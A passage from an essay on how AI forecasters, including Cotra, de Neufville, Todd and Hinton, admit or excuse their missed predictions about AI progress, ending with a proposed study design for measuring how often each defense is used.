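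The 2050s are a long way off, so nobody has missed a date here. Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022, and she has since conceded that a more recent forecast was too low. In January 2026 she predicted that AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, by the end of the year. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought the year-end figure would be over 100 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

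### Whether it is easier to admit having been too cautious

Todd, Cotra and the forecaster Robert de Neufville all admitted to expecting too little from AI, as Lifland had in 2022. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool for forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he still thought the comparison had probably been true when he made it, but he no longer doubted that language models were suitable. By contrast, all seven forecasters expected too much in the predictions listed in the table, and none fully conceded those errors.

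Part of the difference arises because, when AI reaches a milestone early, the forecaster logically can't say that the event is still coming, that it nearly happened or that something blocked it. The main excuses left are that the test was poor or that the result was a fluke. A forecaster who expected too little can also see the error before the forecast date, as Cotra did ten months early, whereas one who expected too much can wait until the deadline and then set a new one.

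The same explanation can also sound humbler when a forecast misses in one direction than in the other. Todd said, in effect, that he had been right about what was driving progress but wrong about its speed, and Hinton said much the same about radiology. People tend to hear Todd's explanation as a confession and Hinton's as an excuse, although Todd also explained what had gone wrong in his reasoning.

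Their interests may also make these misses easier to admit. Todd writes regularly about AGI, and de Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so their subject becomes more important if AI is moving faster than they thought. Someone known for arguing that AI will stall would find it harder to admit that progress is faster than expected. This doesn't make Todd's and de Neufville's admissions wrong, and anyone can check Todd's against the scores.

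Epoch AI's review has a hint of this imbalance. Epoch AI attributed the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified partly to chance and advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of it. But it suggested that the underestimate of revenue might mean AI is an even bigger deal than people had thought. The sizes of the errors justify some of the difference, since the SWE-bench forecast was seven points too high while revenue was nearly double the forecast. Epoch AI was also cautious about reading much into the overestimate of public concern. That forecast was more than three times the actual figure, but the percentages were small and many people had probably just picked a round number.

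The forecasters who conceded errors also had different habits from those in the table. Todd and Cotra give numbers, ranges and dates, and expect to check them later. Forecasters with these habits may concede errors in either direction. The AI Futures Project's record supports this. It published a grade showing that events had moved more slowly than its scenario predicted, and later said that its revised model had been too cautious.

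Skeptics who underestimated AI progress would provide a better test, because fast progress threatens their theory as well as their dates. Only two of the 44 misses in Keenable's list were of this kind. Rodney Brooks predicted that the deep-learning era would end by 2020, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a prediction about chess in the 1960s. Skeptics may be rare in such lists because they often criticize other people's dates without giving their own. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's breakthrough in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus's verdict had no deadline, so it couldn't lapse as Schmidt's forecast could have.

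### A study that could count the defenses

To measure how often AI forecasters use each defense, researchers would need to choose which forecasts to study before anyone knows the results. They could include every dated forecast made over two years in certain surveys, company announcements and forecasting sites, whether or not the forecaster is famous. They would also decide in advance where to look for replies and for how long, for example in each forecaster's own posts and published interviews during the year after the deadline. They could then count a forecaster as silent if they found no reply there in that time.

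After that year, the researchers would ask every forecaster an open question about the result before showing them Tetlock's statements to rate. This would reveal how many people agree with a defense they hadn't thought of themselves. It would also make the AI results comparable with those from 1998.

At least two coders would classify each reply independently, without knowing who wrote it. Removing names won't always hide the writer, because a reply that mentions radiologists and 2016 is recognizably Hinton's. The researchers should therefore report how often the coders agreed and publish the replies with their codes. Other people would use evidence about the event itself to judge whether each defense was justified.

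The study also needs forecasters whose predictions came true, for comparison. Suppose 30% of the forecasters who missed say the outcome was close. If 30% of those who were right also say so, the remark probably reflects the event rather than a wish to protect a record. If only 15% do, the gap needs explaining. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 120 forecasters in each group, and more if many of them had predicted the same event, because their replies would then depend on the same facts.

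The 421 people in the AI Digest survey would make a good pilot group. Their forecasts are on record, the results are known, and many of them must have been too high on one question and too low on another. Researchers could ask the same person about both errors to see whether people concede more readily when they expected too little, without comparing Todd with Musk. But most of these forecasters are early in their careers and have little public reputation to protect, so they may concede more easily than the head of an AI company.
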